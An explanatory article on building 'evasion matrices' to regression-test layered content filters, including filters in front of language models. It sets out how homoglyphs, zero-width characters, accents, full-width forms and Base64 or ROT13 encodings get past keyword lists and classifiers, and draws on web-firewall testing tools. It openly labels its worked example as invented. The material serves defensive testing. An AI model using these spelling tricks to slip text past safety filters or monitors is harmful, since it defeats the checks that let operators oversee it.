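# The evasion matrix in testing layered AI content filters, and its use as a regression test

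## How layered filters read text, and why spelling changes matter

An evasion matrix is a table for testing a content filter. Each row is an altered spelling of a term the filter should block, each column is a layer of the filter, and each cell records whether that layer caught that spelling. A layer is any step that changes or judges text. The filters that chat services, forums and e-mail providers run are usually chains of layers, often added at different times and for different reasons, so a disguised word that one layer catches may pass the next. An operator can fill in the same table again after changing the filter to see what the change broke, so the table also serves as a regression test.

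"Evasion matrix" is best read as a plain description of the table. It is unclear whether any part of the security trade uses it as a fixed term, so readers looking for comparable work will do better searching for "robustness test", "coverage table" or "adversarial attack".

### One word on its way through a filter

Suppose a filter's owner has put the harmless word "cocoa" on the list of blocked terms. This makes it a seed term, an entry that a tester can rewrite into variants, which keep the meaning but change the characters. A user then types "Cocoa" into a chat window.

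A filter receives text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives each character its own number, which W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* calls a code point. In the usual hexadecimal notation, lower-case "cocoa" is U+0063, U+006F, U+0063, U+006F, U+0061.

The first layer is commonly a normaliser, which takes in code points and returns them in a standard form, so that "Cocoa" and "COCOA" both become "cocoa". The Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains the Unicode standard, publishes a table for upper and lower case. The table groups characters that convert to one another when their case changes, and picks one member of each group, usually a lower-case letter, to represent it.

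The keyword list then compares the normalised text, number by number, with its stored terms and returns a match or no match. A match may decide the result by itself, or it may only raise a flag that a later layer takes into account.

Many filters add a classifier, a statistical model trained on labelled examples to tell forbidden text from permitted text. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a list of their ID numbers. A common word such as "cocoa" may be one token or two. The classifier receives this list instead of the letters and returns a score, which is turned into a verdict by a threshold the operator has chosen.

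If the message passes, it goes to the main model, the large language model that answers the user. This model also has a tokeniser, often a different one. Depending on the design, it receives either the normalised text or the message as the user typed it. An output check then receives the model's reply, sometimes together with the message, and decides whether to release or withhold the reply. Products differ in which of these layers they have and in what order. A forum or e-mail system may have no main model, and the last reader in the chain is then a person.

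Layered filters are weak where one layer interprets text differently from the next. In the security section of its core standard, the Unicode Consortium describes a module that screens for prohibited text but misses an alternative form of it, which a later module then treats as the prohibited text. It adds that whether anyone can exploit this gap depends on the system. A spelling that gets past the keyword list does no harm if nothing downstream can interpret it. The harmful variants are those that a judging layer and a later reader interpret differently, so testing one layer alone cannot find them.

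If the last letter of "cocoa" is replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, the keyword list no longer matches the word, because its fifth number is U+0430 instead of U+0061. The effect on the classifier is less certain. Many tokenisers build their vocabulary from bytes, the units in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the usual storage format, a Latin "a" takes one byte and the Cyrillic letter takes two. A full-width letter, the broad form used in East Asian typesetting, takes three, so "cocoa" in full-width letters takes fifteen bytes instead of five. The tokeniser splits the altered text in different places and returns different numbers, so what the classifier learned about the ordinary token for "cocoa" may no longer apply.

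Changes of this sort barely hinder human readers. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, wrote a program that replaces each character, with a chosen probability, by a similar one. They asked six people with native or near-native English to restore the original sentences. With the probability at 80 per cent, the six still recovered at least 93 per cent of the characters on average. Where the program only added accents to letters, they restored 75 per cent of the sentences exactly, against 72.5 per cent for untouched text. Fewer of the untouched sentences had quotation marks, which often caused copying mistakes in the accented set, and annotators make mistakes on clean text too. Under the same kind of change, the language software of the time lost up to 82 per cent of its performance on tasks from grammatical tagging to detecting toxic comments.

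The 82 per cent figure comes from small recurrent networks and an early form of contextual word representation, so it can't be assumed to hold for a classifier in service today. The explanation, that ordinary text contains little information about what a letter looks like, has held up better. When Eger and colleagues checked which characters their standard model represented as similar to "e", they found mostly unrelated signs, many of them Chinese characters, even after training on a billion-word corpus. The remedies they tried, including training on altered text and rule-based repair, helped a good deal but did not restore performance to its level on clean text.

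### Five families of change

Testers group variants by the kind of change that produces them, because a fix usually works on a whole group or on none of it.

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different code points, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter at the end of "Cocoа". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also called Unicode Technical Standard 39, distinguishes words that mix alphabets, such as "paypal" with two Cyrillic letters, from words written entirely in lookalikes from another alphabet, such as "scope" in Cyrillic letters. A check for mixed alphabets catches only the first kind. Digits can also replace letters, and the Unicode Consortium suggests that security-conscious programs test explicitly for known cases such as "MICROS0FT" with a zero.

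Zero-width characters normally take up no visible space. Inserting U+200B, the zero-width space, after the second letter of "cocoa" puts an invisible character between "co" and "coa", but the word still looks like "cocoa" on screen. These characters also have legitimate uses. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes the zero-width space as marking where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which put no visible spaces between words. The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, keeps two letters from connecting in scripts such as Arabic.

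Combining characters are marks that attach to the character before them. The last letter of "cocoá", for example, can be written as a plain "a" followed by U+0301, the combining acute accent. Unicode allows more than one mark per letter, so the Unicode Consortium lists two optional checks for security-minded software. One forbids the same mark twice in a row, and the other forbids runs of more than four marks. Neither check would flag the single accent in "cocoá".

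Compatibility forms are alternative versions of ordinary characters. Many are in Unicode so that text can be converted to and from older character sets without loss. Examples include full-width letters, as in "ｃｏｃｏａ", circled digits, superscripts, and the bold or sans-serif letters of mathematical notation.

Encodings rewrite the whole word by a rule that software can reverse. Base64, which e-mail systems use to carry files as plain characters, turns "cocoa" into "Y29jb2E=". A person cannot read this at sight, so it is of little use for getting a word past a forum's filter to human readers. Many language models can decode it, so it is a useful test case for a filter placed in front of one. Testers of web firewalls had long sent each test input in several encodings for a similar reason.

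### What normalisation repairs

Unicode defines four normalisation forms, each of which gives equivalent strings a single representation. Programmers often apply one expecting it to clean up disguised text, but it does so only when the form treats the disguised and plain versions as equivalent.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike, such as "á" as one code point and "á" as a letter plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and also covers characters that may look different, such as a full-width letter and an ordinary one, or "¼" and "1/4".

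All four forms start by splitting characters into parts. NFD (Normalization Form D, for decomposition) replaces each composite character with its canonical parts, then puts combining marks in a fixed order. NFC does the same, then recombines the parts wherever the standard has a suitable composite. NFKD and NFKC follow the same steps as NFD and NFC, respectively, but also split compatibility equivalents. The K stands for compatibility because C already stood for composition.

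In the accented variant, NFC joins the "a" and the accent into the single code point U+00E1, and NFD splits them again. Either result is consistent, which helps if the blocked list contains accented words, but neither matches the unaccented "a" in "cocoa". NFC and NFD leave the full-width variant unchanged, while NFKC and NFKD turn it into plain "cocoa". All four forms leave the Cyrillic letter unchanged because it is a separate letter, not an equivalent of the Latin one. Even NFC replaces a few other look-alikes, such as the ohm sign, which becomes the Greek letter omega. All four forms also keep the zero-width space. Base64 text consists of ASCII characters (basic Latin letters, digits and signs), and the Unicode Consortium notes that all four forms leave ASCII text unchanged.

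The K forms come with a warning against applying them blindly to arbitrary text. They turn "i⁹" into "i9", which means something different in a formula. This is a reason for a filter to normalise a temporary copy, match against that copy and leave the original unchanged. The Unicode Consortium recommends the K forms for this kind of loose matching. The drawback is that the filter layer then checks different text from the text the model receives.

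Later processing can also undo normalisation. The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, because an accent at the start of the second may combine with a letter at the end of the first. A filter that processes a message or a reply in chunks therefore has to normalise again across each join. Changing letter case can also undo normalisation in a few instances.

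### Comparing skeletons

For look-alike letters the relevant tool is the skeleton of Unicode Technical Standard 39. It rests on a data file, confusables.txt, that maps each of several thousand characters to a prototype, the character or characters that it resembles. The Unicode Consortium defines the core of the procedure for a string X in four steps:

1. Convert X to NFD.
2. Remove every character that has the property "default ignorable", a label for characters that software may leave undisplayed when it does not support them.
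3. Replace each remaining character by its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings X and Y are confusable if and only if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y). The four steps are enough for Latin or Cyrillic text. If the text contains letters from a right-to-left script, such as Hebrew or Arabic, the full definition requires first putting the characters in the order they would appear on screen.

The first two steps leave "Cocoа", with its Cyrillic ending, unchanged. The third step replaces the Cyrillic letter with a Latin "a", so the result matches the skeleton of the seed term. The second step removes the zero-width character U+200B from the zero-width variant, because it is one of the default-ignorable characters listed in UnicodeFYI's *Standardmäßig ignorierbar*, a page on an independent reference site. The accented variant still doesn't match after all three steps, because an accent is neither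 ignorable nor part of the prototype of "a".

The skeleton procedure may miss full-width letters. It uses NFD, which does not change them, so it catches a full-width letter only if the data file contains it. UnicodeFYI says the file contains full-width "A", but the Unicode Consortium says compatibility variants were not a primary focus when it collected the data. A filter that needs to catch these variants should also run NFKC.

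| Variant family, with example | NFC or NFD | NFKC or NFKD | Skeleton comparison | Another operation that undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph: Cyrillic last letter in "cocoа" | No | No | Yes, if the data file has the pair | A mapping table of the operator's own |
| Zero-width character: U+200B inside "cocoa" | No | No | Yes | Deleting default-ignorable characters |
| Combining character: "cocoá" | No | No | No | NFD, then deleting combining marks |
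| Compatibility form: "ｃｏｃｏａ" | No | Yes | For some letters only | None needed after NFKC |
| Encoding: "Y29jb2E=" | No | No | No | Decoding, then filtering the result |

No single column repairs every row, and most of the repairs damage other text. Deleting combining marks turns "résumé" into "resume". Deleting zero-width characters can change the meaning of Persian words. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, the same sequence of letters means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it.

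The Unicode Consortium says that skeletons should not be used as a normalisation. They turn the digit 1 into a lower-case "l", for example, so a classifier given skeletons instead of messages would receive damaged text. The comparison is also deliberately broad. If X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, X and Z count as confusable even if they look different. A harmless word in one alphabet can share its skeleton with a blocked word in another, just as the Russian word "сор", which means litter, shares one with the English "cop". The standard addresses identifiers such as user names and domain names, where a false alarm blocks one registration. False alarms would be far more frequent in running text, especially in a service with Russian-speaking users.

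Two filters with the same components can also give different rows in the matrix if those components run in a different order. Capital "B" and the Greek capital beta look the same in most fonts, but the Unicode Consortium points out that their lower-case forms, "b" and "β", differ. A normaliser that lower-cases first therefore removes the resemblance before the skeleton step begins. NFKC and the confusables file map 31 characters to different targets, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a post on the personal blog paultendo, so the result for those characters depends on which step runs first.

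### The matrix as a regression test

A regression test is a fixed set of inputs that is rerun after a program changes, to find what used to work and no longer does. It needs stored results from before the change, called the baseline run. For an evasion matrix, the inputs are the variants, and the most important finding is the negative flip, a variant that the old version of the filter handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. An overall catch rate can hide these flips. If a new classifier catches ten more full-width variants but misses ten variants with zero-width characters that the old one caught, the total stays the same.

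A software update can change what a filter catches even if nobody thinks of it as a change to the filter. The Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026) announces a new version of ICU, a library that many products use to handle text. The new version moves to Unicode 18, which added 13,007 characters. This is nearly harmless for the four normalisation forms, because the Consortium guarantees that a string normalises to the same result under every version from 4.1 onwards in which all its characters exist. Skeletons have no such guarantee. A character that mapped to one prototype in the old data may map to another in the new, and the Consortium tells implementers to recompute any stored skeletons. If an operator saved the skeletons of the blocked terms and a routine update later replaced the library, the filter would compare new skeletons of incoming text with old skeletons of the list.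 Some matches could then fail without an error message, while plain "cocoa" might still match.

An update can also require new rows in the matrix. With Unicode 18, the Unicode Consortium added advice that software should make improper uses of variation selectors visible. These are invisible characters that select the form of the character before them. The Consortium added the advice because research showed that sequences of these characters can be used to attack AI applications. A matrix from an earlier year may well have no row for them, and re-running it without one would not reveal the gap.

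## Web firewall tests that set the pattern

A web application firewall screens requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks, such as database commands typed into a search box. Its rules have the same weakness as a keyword list, because an attacker can write one attack in several encodings and a rule may recognise only some of them. Two open-source projects tested for this before chat services built on language models were common. GoTestWAF, from the security company Wallarm, generates disguised requests in bulk and counts how many a firewall blocks. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free set of firewall rules from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, and its developers test each rule separately. An evasion matrix can use GoTestWAF's method to produce its rows and the CRS method to fill in separate columns.

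### Payloads, encoders and positions

The GoTestWAF repository dates to January 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Novikov (2021) wrote in *Open Source WAF testing tools*, a post to a security mailing list, that the tool had no vendor-specific parts and that users could add their own payloads in simple text files.

The project's documentation, Wallarm's *GoTestWAF*, describes three lists in each test file. Payloads are the attack texts. Encoders are ways of rewriting them, and there are six, including Base64, URL encoding and "Plain", which leaves the payload as it is. Placeholders are positions in the request, such as the address, a header or a form field, and there are seventeen. The tool combines every entry in each list with every entry in the others:

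requests = payloads × encoders × placeholders

Wallarm's example has two payloads, three encoders (Base64, JSUnicode and URL) and one placeholder, a parameter in the web address. The tool puts each payload in that parameter once in each encoding, so it sends 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 requests.

That example has no plain control. If a Base64 request gets through, the tester can't tell whether the encoding defeated the firewall or the firewall would have missed the payload anyway. Adding the Plain encoder raises the count to eight and shows which explanation is right. Multiplication can also produce redundant rows. Standard URL encoding leaves ordinary letters unchanged, so "cocoa" alone would be sent in the same form under URL and Plain, and the report would count one result twice.

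GoTestWAF classifies each request by the status code in the reply. By default, 403 means blocked and 200 or 404 means passed. Before the main run, it sends a trial attack to check that the firewall is blocking attacks. The report lists the number of requests sent and how many were blocked, bypassed, unresolved or failed. A result is unresolved if, for example, the application and the firewall would both return the same code. A "bypassed" request got through the firewall, but the application behind it would not necessarily decode the attack.

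The documentation prints a sample run from 8 February 2024 against a firewall that the tool could not identify. Of 1,812 attack requests with a clear result, the firewall blocked 890, or 49.12 per cent. A separate table covers 216 harmless texts, of which it wrongly blocked 31, or 14.35 per cent. Some rows of the attack table need careful reading:

| Test case in Wallarm's sample run | Sent | Blocked | Bypassed | Unresolved | Printed percentage |
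|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script injection, community test set | 524 | 502 | 22 | 0 | 95.80 |
| Script injection, OWASP test set | 504 | 167 | 336 | 1 | 33.20 |
| NoSQL database injection | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0.00 |
| File inclusion, multipart form | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.00 |
| gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Three rows show 0.00 per cent for different reasons. The firewall missed every NoSQL request, the tool could not interpret any reply to the multipart requests, and the tool sent no gRPC requests because no gRPC connection was available. A matrix that allows only "caught" and "missed" would not distinguish these cases. The same firewall scored 96 per cent on one script-injection set and 33 per cent on the other, which shows how much a catch rate depends on who chose the test items.

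The run's overall score of 46.97 per cent is the average of a score for programming interfaces and a score for ordinary web pages. The interface score is based on only 38 requests with a clear result. These count for as much as the other 1,774 attacks and all 216 harmless texts together, so the overall score is a poor basis for comparing two versions of a firewall.

GoTestWAF can now build valid requests from a formal description of an application's interface. It can also import CRS tests, covering nine rule categories by default. It writes reports as PDF, HTML or JSON, and its log includes a fingerprint of the test cases, so an operator could confirm that two runs had the same inputs. Ecosyste.ms last checked the repository in April 2025, when the latest change was from February of that year.

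### One test file per rule

GoTestWAF records only the firewall's final decision, so its results amount to a matrix with one column. The CRS tests also record which rule produced the decision. A CRS rule is typically a numbered text pattern that runs inside a firewall engine such as ModSecurity or Coraza.

OWASP CRS's *Contribution Guidelines* say that each rule should come with tests, in a file named after the rule, such as 911100.yaml for rule 911100. A positive test sends a request that the rule should catch, and it succeeds if the rule's number appears in the firewall's log. A negative test sends a legitimate request, such as one containing the guidelines' example "ping pong tables", and succeeds if the number is absent. Both kinds are needed because a rule could pass every positive test by matching all requests, or every negative test by matching none.

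The practice dates from 2017. That August, OWASP CRS released version 1.0 of FTW, the Framework for Testing WAFs, which it had developed with researchers from Fastly, a company that delivers web content for other sites. The rule set already had more than 1,500 test cases. A month later, OWASP CRS announced that it would require tests for all new rules and most changes to existing ones.

Operators can also write such pairs for their own settings. Bullut (2025), in *Request For Guides on Testing ModSecurity C.R.S. Deployment Effectiveness*, asked the project's mailing list how to check an installation. Andrew Howe replied that both main versions of CRS have positive and negative tests for practically every rule. He also advised adding two kinds of test whenever an operator makes an exception to stop a false alarm. One confirms that the false alarm stays fixed, and the other confirms that the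 exception is no wider than intended, for instance by sending the request to a different address and checking that the firewall still blocks it. The same advice would suit a chat filter with a list of permitted phrases.

Fastly found that it needed the rule number as well as the status code. Peron explains in *Building the WAF test harness* that an unrelated rule may have blocked the request, and that one test attack set off dozens of rules. Fastly therefore tags each request with the time, the rule number and the test number, then looks up the tag in the firewall's log. Tests of an AI filter need the same detail. If a keyword list blocks a variant that the classifier would have missed, a test that records only the final refusal won't reveal the miss until someone removes the word from the list.

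OWASP CRS's *Testing the Rule Set* has the engine log matches without blocking, so one rule's match does not stop later rules from examining the request. It also selects the strictest of the rule set's four "paranoia levels". Higher levels add more aggressive rules but cause more false alarms. A chat filter whose first layer ends the process would need a similar log-only test mode to fill in the remaining columns.

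### Running the tests on every change

The project now uses go-ftw, which replaced the original FTW. According to OWASP CRS's *Go-FTW*, the runner handles each test in four steps:

1. Send a request that writes a marker into the firewall's log.
2. Send the test request.
3. Send another marker request, and repeat it until the marker appears in the log.
4. Compare the log entries for the test with the rule numbers that should and should not be there.

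The markers are necessary because the runner could otherwise search for a match before the server had written it to the log. A test can also require that its rule be the only one to fire. For testers who can't access the log, as with many hosted firewalls, go-ftw has a "cloud mode" that relies on status codes alone, which reduces the matrix to one column again.

A sample run in the documentation completes 2,354 tests in about 19 seconds. That is fast enough to run every test after each change, and the CRS developers do so automatically through GitHub, which hosts their code.

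Peron describes the equivalent process at Fastly. When an engineer proposes a rule change, an automated system sets up a fresh copy of the caching engine, translates the rules into Fastly's own configuration language, runs the tests and matches the results with the logs. Because the system rebuilds the whole chain, a failure can also reveal a fault in the translator or the engine. Some rules relied on decoding that the web server was supposed to have done already, while in other cases the text was decoded twice. Another rule converted text to lower case, but the linked rule that made the comparison did not. Fastly's translator sometimes put the conversion steps in the wrong order. Anyone building a matrix for a chat filter should expect similar faults, because the result can also depend on whether case conversion comes before or after the look-alike check.

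Some tests fail for acceptable reasons. For example, a request with an invalid host name never reaches Fastly's firewall, and an old test may no longer fit a revised rule. Fastly used a reference installation of ModSecurity to establish which failures to expect, and those failures do not block a change. In go-ftw, the operator can list tests to ignore or to count as passed and, according to the documentation, should add a comment giving the reason. Such lists need regular review. One line in the documentation's example ignores every test whose rule number begins with 920, so any new failure in that group would go unreported.

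### Harmless text in bulk

A few negative tests per rule are a poor measure of how often a firewall will block ordinary writing. In Wallarm's *Testing ModSecurity for false positives by books texts*, a short script sends lines from books to a firewall running CRS and saves the lines the firewall blocks. The go-ftw runner has a similar function, which by default uses sentences from a public collection of news text.

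In the documentation's examples, 10,000 English sentences produced 408 false positives (4.08 per cent), and 10,000 German sentences produced 44 (0.44 per cent). The rate in one language is evidently a poor guide to the rate in another, even when the rules target computer code.

The English figure probably overstates the number of sentences affected, because it is the sum of the counts for the individual rules. Two closely numbered rules account for 198 each in English and 19 each in German, which suggests that they fire on the same sentences. If so, the firewall flagged at most 210 English sentences, about 2.1 per cent. A false-positive rate for a layered filter should count each harmless item once, however many layers flag it.

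The CRS developers want to use this function to compare two versions of the rules and to check every proposed change for new false positives. The go-ftw documentation still lists both uses as future work.

### The Core Rule Set in 2026

OWASP CRS moved from infrequent releases to a monthly schedule with *Let CRS 4 be your valentine* (2024). *Announcing CRS v4.25 LTS* (2026) added a slower line for operators who want fewer changes, with security fixes until the third quarter of 2027. On that line, the developers avoid updating the test runner and its surrounding software unless necessary. This makes results easier to compare, because a new test failure is more likely to come from a change in the rules than from a change in the test software.

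Even small maintenance changes have caused regressions. In 2022 the developers copied a change from the main version into the older 3.3 line, and some rules meant for paranoia level 2 became active at level 1, the default. The change did not weaken protection, but users at the default level got unexpected false positives. A test suite of only attacks would have missed the fault.

A passing suite also does not prove that there are no gaps. In July 2026 the project fixed two high-severity vulnerabilities that it said affected all previous releases, including versions that had been through years of regression tests. The older lines received one of the fixes with a switch for turning it off temporarily, but according to OWASP CRS's *CRS versions 4.28.0, 4.25.1 LTS, and 3.3.10 released* (2026), the switch did not work on one engine until that engine was updated. Three more vulnerabilities followed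 in versions 4.30.0 and 4.25.2, and each such discovery has to become a new test.

The latest version, 4.31.0, dates from 23 November 2026. For operators still moving from CRS 3 to CRS 4, the project also recommends sending a copy of live traffic to the new version while the old one keeps answering users. This reveals differences on real requests that the test files don't cover.

### What transfers to AI filters

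Tests of AI filters can build their cases by the same multiplication. Seed terms replace payloads, variant families replace encoders, and the position may be the user's message, an uploaded document or the model's reply. Paired tests also carry over, with benign twins as the negative cases when the layer is a classifier. Running the tests automatically on every change is just as useful, although calls to a large model cost more and take longer than pattern matching.

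Results are less stable for AI filters, however. A CRS rule gives the same result for the same request as long as the engine, the settings and the rule stay the same. In CRS 3, each rule that fires adds to a score, and the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold. A tester can trace that total back to numbered rules. A classifier's score can't be traced to rules in this way, and retraining can shift it for every variant at once. If the threshold is 0.80, a variant that drops from 0.81 to 0.79 becomes a miss, while one that drops from 0.99 to 0.82 still counts as caught. The matrix should therefore store the score beside the verdict. A hosted model may also give different results for the same text from one call to the next, so its cells need repeated runs.

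The CRS has one test file per rule, an arrangement with no exact counterpart in tests of AI filters. Editing one firewall rule usually leaves most of the others working as before, but retraining a classifier can change any result, so engineers have to rerun every row of the matrix.

Testers of AI filters also have to work harder to check whether a variant still means anything to the model. Web standards define how a server should decode a URL, so a firewall tester can work out what the application will receive. No standard defines which altered spellings a language model can read, so the tester has to try each variant on the model itself, and again when the model changes.

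## A matrix built step by step

The filter in this example and all its results are invented. The filter has a normaliser, a keyword list and a classifier. The normaliser applies NFKC, lower-cases the text, deletes zero-width characters, strips common accents and replaces look-alike letters from a small table. The keyword list receives the normalised text, while the classifier receives the message as the user typed it. The filter blocks a message if either the keyword list or the classifier flags it.

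### Choosing seeds and controls

Testers can test the keyword list with harmless marker words. They add a word such as "cocoa" to a copy of the list that only the test system uses, then check whether the filter still recognises the word in altered spellings. Marker words don't work for the classifier, because it would be right to let "cocoa" through. Testing the classifier requires examples that people have labelled as harmful, which the team keeps in a restricted store and never includes in its reports.

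Each of the 20 seeds in the example is a short labelled message with one marker word inserted. The tester first runs each message with and without its marker word, and replaces the word if it noticeably changes the classifier's score. The test code then alters both the marker word and the words that make the message harmful, so both layers have something to catch in every row.

Comparing the layers can't replace these labels. *After the Party* (2026) examined three security scanners on a registry of add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. Each scanner returned a usable result for at least 97 per cent of the listings, yet they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all three covered, or about 38 per cent. The researchers had to build a reference set to find out which scanner was right. The most sensitive scanner found only 61 per cent of the items in that set that it should have flagged.

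The tester also runs every seed unaltered, as a plain control. In the example, both layers catch all 20.

To make the benign twins, the tester writes 20 harmless messages without marker words and applies the same changes to them. The messages should resemble the seeds in length, topic and origin. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against prompts that get a model to break its rules, reports that one safeguard, a probe that reads a model's internal activity, separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful text from harmless. A classifier that also distinguished collections rather than harm would look accurate in a matrix whose harmful and harmless rows came from different sources.

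| Type of row | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | 20 seeds × 5 families × 4 changes = 400 | Measure the miss rate |
| Plain controls | 20 | Confirm that each layer catches the seed at all |
| Benign twins | 20 messages × 5 families × 4 changes = 400 | Measure over-blocking |
| Unaltered harmless messages | 20 | Show which false alarms occur without any change |

That makes 840 rows. With one verdict each from the keyword list, the classifier and the whole filter, a complete run produces 2,520 verdicts.

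### Generating the variants

A script should generate the variants, because hand-typed ones are hard to reproduce and some text editors silently change unusual characters. The team keeps the script under version control and fixes the random seed so that the same version gives the same output. It also stores the output, because a later update to a text library could change the variants, and the team might mistake the effect for a change in the filter.

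Four changes per family are enough to show whether a fix covers the whole family or only one member. In the encoding family, the script uses Base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 (which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet) and Base64 applied twice. Hexadecimal turns "cocoa" into "636f636f61", and ROT13 turns it into "pbpbn". In the homoglyph family, the four changes use characters from different alphabets and replace different numbers of letters.

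Each row gets a permanent identifier made from its seed, family and change, such as 07-homoglyph-1. If the team adds a sixth family, the old rows keep their identifiers and remain comparable. The script should also report when two changes produce the same text, which happens easily in short words with only one replaceable letter.

### Checking meaning and delivery

Before the first run, the tester discards or replaces any variant that has lost its meaning. A tester who did this after seeing the results would be tempted to explain away the misses.

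Limits on the changes help. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) set three limits on their visible changes to spam messages. They altered only words from a list of the 500 most frequent spam keywords, changed at most one character in each, and left web addresses, e-mail addresses and phone numbers alone. A scam message with a broken link would be harmless even if every filter let it through.

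A variant within these limits may still be unreadable, so for a forum, someone who hasn't seen the seed should read the variant and write down what it means. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), which studied hidden marks made from look-alike and invisible characters in 40 languages, found that different visibility checks disagree. A letter from another alphabet can look identical to the original and still set off a mixed-alphabet detector. A compatibility form never sets off that detector but often looks wider. How both look depends on the installed fonts, so the reader should use the same kind of screen and font as the service's users.

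If the filter protects a language model, the tester gives the model each variant with the filter switched off and checks whether the model responds to the hidden meaning. A prompt that fails without any filter can't reveal much about the filter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* includes a similar control, running its attack prompts on the undefended model as well as on each safeguard.

A readable variant may still not arrive intact. Salman and colleagues checked this by sending ten messages for each kind of change, over SMS and its successor RCS, from one Samsung phone to another Samsung phone and an iPhone. Zero-width characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both phones both ways. A control character that reverses the displayed order of letters did not, because the sending app corrupted it while composing the message. The researchers therefore excluded reordering from their real-world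 threat model. They tested only one sending phone, so another app might give a different result.

In a web chat, the browser's input box, the programming interface and any database that stores the message before filtering can change a variant's text. The tester sends each variant through the real input box and compares the code points that reach the filter with those the script produced. If they differ, the tester marks the row "not delivered" instead of recording a verdict.

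*PerceptFence* (2026) applies the same principle to images. It describes a filter that hides private data from AI assistants watching a shared screen. Software must first recognise the text in the picture, and the researchers counted only the 968 test items that survived this step. The filter neutralised 889 of them, or 91.8 per cent. Test reports should also give the number of items that did not survive, because they could survive with better recognition software.

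### Running the layers

The tester runs the matrix twice. The first run tests each judging layer on its own, giving it every row in the form it would normally receive. For the keyword list, this is text from the normaliser. The second run sends the messages through the whole filter in its usual order, which shows whether the layers are connected as intended and what verdict a user would get.

Both layers have to receive the same variants, because a real message must get past each layer in turn. Miss rates from separate searches, one for spellings that defeat the keyword list and one for spellings that defeat the classifier, don't show which spellings defeat both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* therefore took the final prompts from attacks on each safeguard and scored all the other safeguards on them.

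The second run can't supply the classifier's miss rate. If the keyword list blocks a message, the filter stops and the classifier never receives it. In the example this happens to 280 of the 400 variants. The classifier receives the other 120, catches 48 and misses 72. Its apparent miss rate then depends on how the tester treats the 280:

| Treatment of the 280 variants that stop at the keyword list | Classifier's apparent miss rate |
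|---|---|
| Count them as missed | 352 of 400, or 88 per cent |
| Leave them out | 72 of 120, or 60 per cent |
| Run the classifier on them separately | 100 of 400, or 25 per cent |

Only the last figure describes the classifier. The 60 per cent figure is correct for the variants that get past the keyword list, but it would change whenever someone edited that list. These 280 cells should therefore have the value "not reached" in the record of the second run.

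A call to a hosted classifier may time out, or the classifier may reject a malformed character. Either result is an error rather than a miss, because the classifier has not judged the text. The tester should repeat the call and, if it keeps failing, report the number of errors beside the miss rate. Salman and colleagues downloaded 33 openly available spam models but could run only 11, because the rest had missing files or configuration errors. It would have been wrong to count the other 22 as models that missed all spam, and a test script makes much the same mistake if it records every empty reply as a miss.

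When a layer fails, the filter still has to handle the message. If it releases a harmful variant, the tester records a miss for the filter and an error for the classifier. Fixing this requires changing the filter's error handling, and retraining the classifier would not help.

### What to record for each row

A bare "caught" or "missed" is too little to explain a later change. This is a fuller record for one variant, showing only the marker word from the message:

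| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Row | 07-homoglyph-1 |
| Marker word as delivered | U+0063 U+006F U+0063 U+006F U+0430 |
| Marker word after normalisation | cocoa |
| Keyword list | Caught |
| Classifier score | 0.74 |
| Classifier threshold | 0.80 |
| Classifier verdict | Missed |
| Tokens received and limit | 61 of 512, not truncated |
| Whole filter | Caught |
| Versions | Script 1.0, normaliser 2.3, test list 14, classifier 5.1 |

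Code points matter because "cocoa" and its homoglyph variant look the same in a spreadsheet. The normalised text shows that the keyword list caught the variant because the look-alike table had replaced the Cyrillic letter. If a later version misses it, the tester can see from the normalised text whether the normaliser or the list failed. Salman and colleagues recorded similar details for the phone apps they tested, including the version, the device, the settings and what counted as a flagged message.

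Two studies of Binoculars, a program that detects machine-written text, show that a catch rate means little without its threshold. Both used texts from the same public benchmark. *NormDetect* (2026) set the threshold so that the program would wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of human texts. The program then caught 75.5 per cent of unedited machine texts but only 2.0 per cent of those with zero-width characters. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) allowed it to wrongly flag 5 per cent of human texts, and it caught 99 per cent of the machine texts with zero-width characters. The studies also differed in their samples and other settings, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

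Some suppliers' services give only coarse scores. One spam service in the SMS study scores messages in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and another from 0 to 6. The researchers used the suppliers' recommended cut-offs, which were above 6 for the first service and above 3 for the second. With scores like these, a variant can drift towards the threshold over several versions while its reported score stays the same.

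### Truncated text

Many classifiers accept a limited number of tokens and ignore the rest. Text with altered spellings reaches this limit sooner because it breaks into more tokens. In *NormDetect*, normalisation reduced the average length of texts with zero-width characters from 506 tokens to 279, and that of homoglyph texts from 489 to 327.

Li and colleagues measured this effect under a 512-token limit, using 5,149 texts in each condition. The limit truncated 5.2 per cent of the clean texts, 87.3 per cent of the homoglyph texts and 99.4 per cent of the zero-width texts. A human reader would have seen almost no difference between the three sets. A content filter with the same limit might never receive a harmful sentence at the end of a long message, even if its classifier could recognise it.

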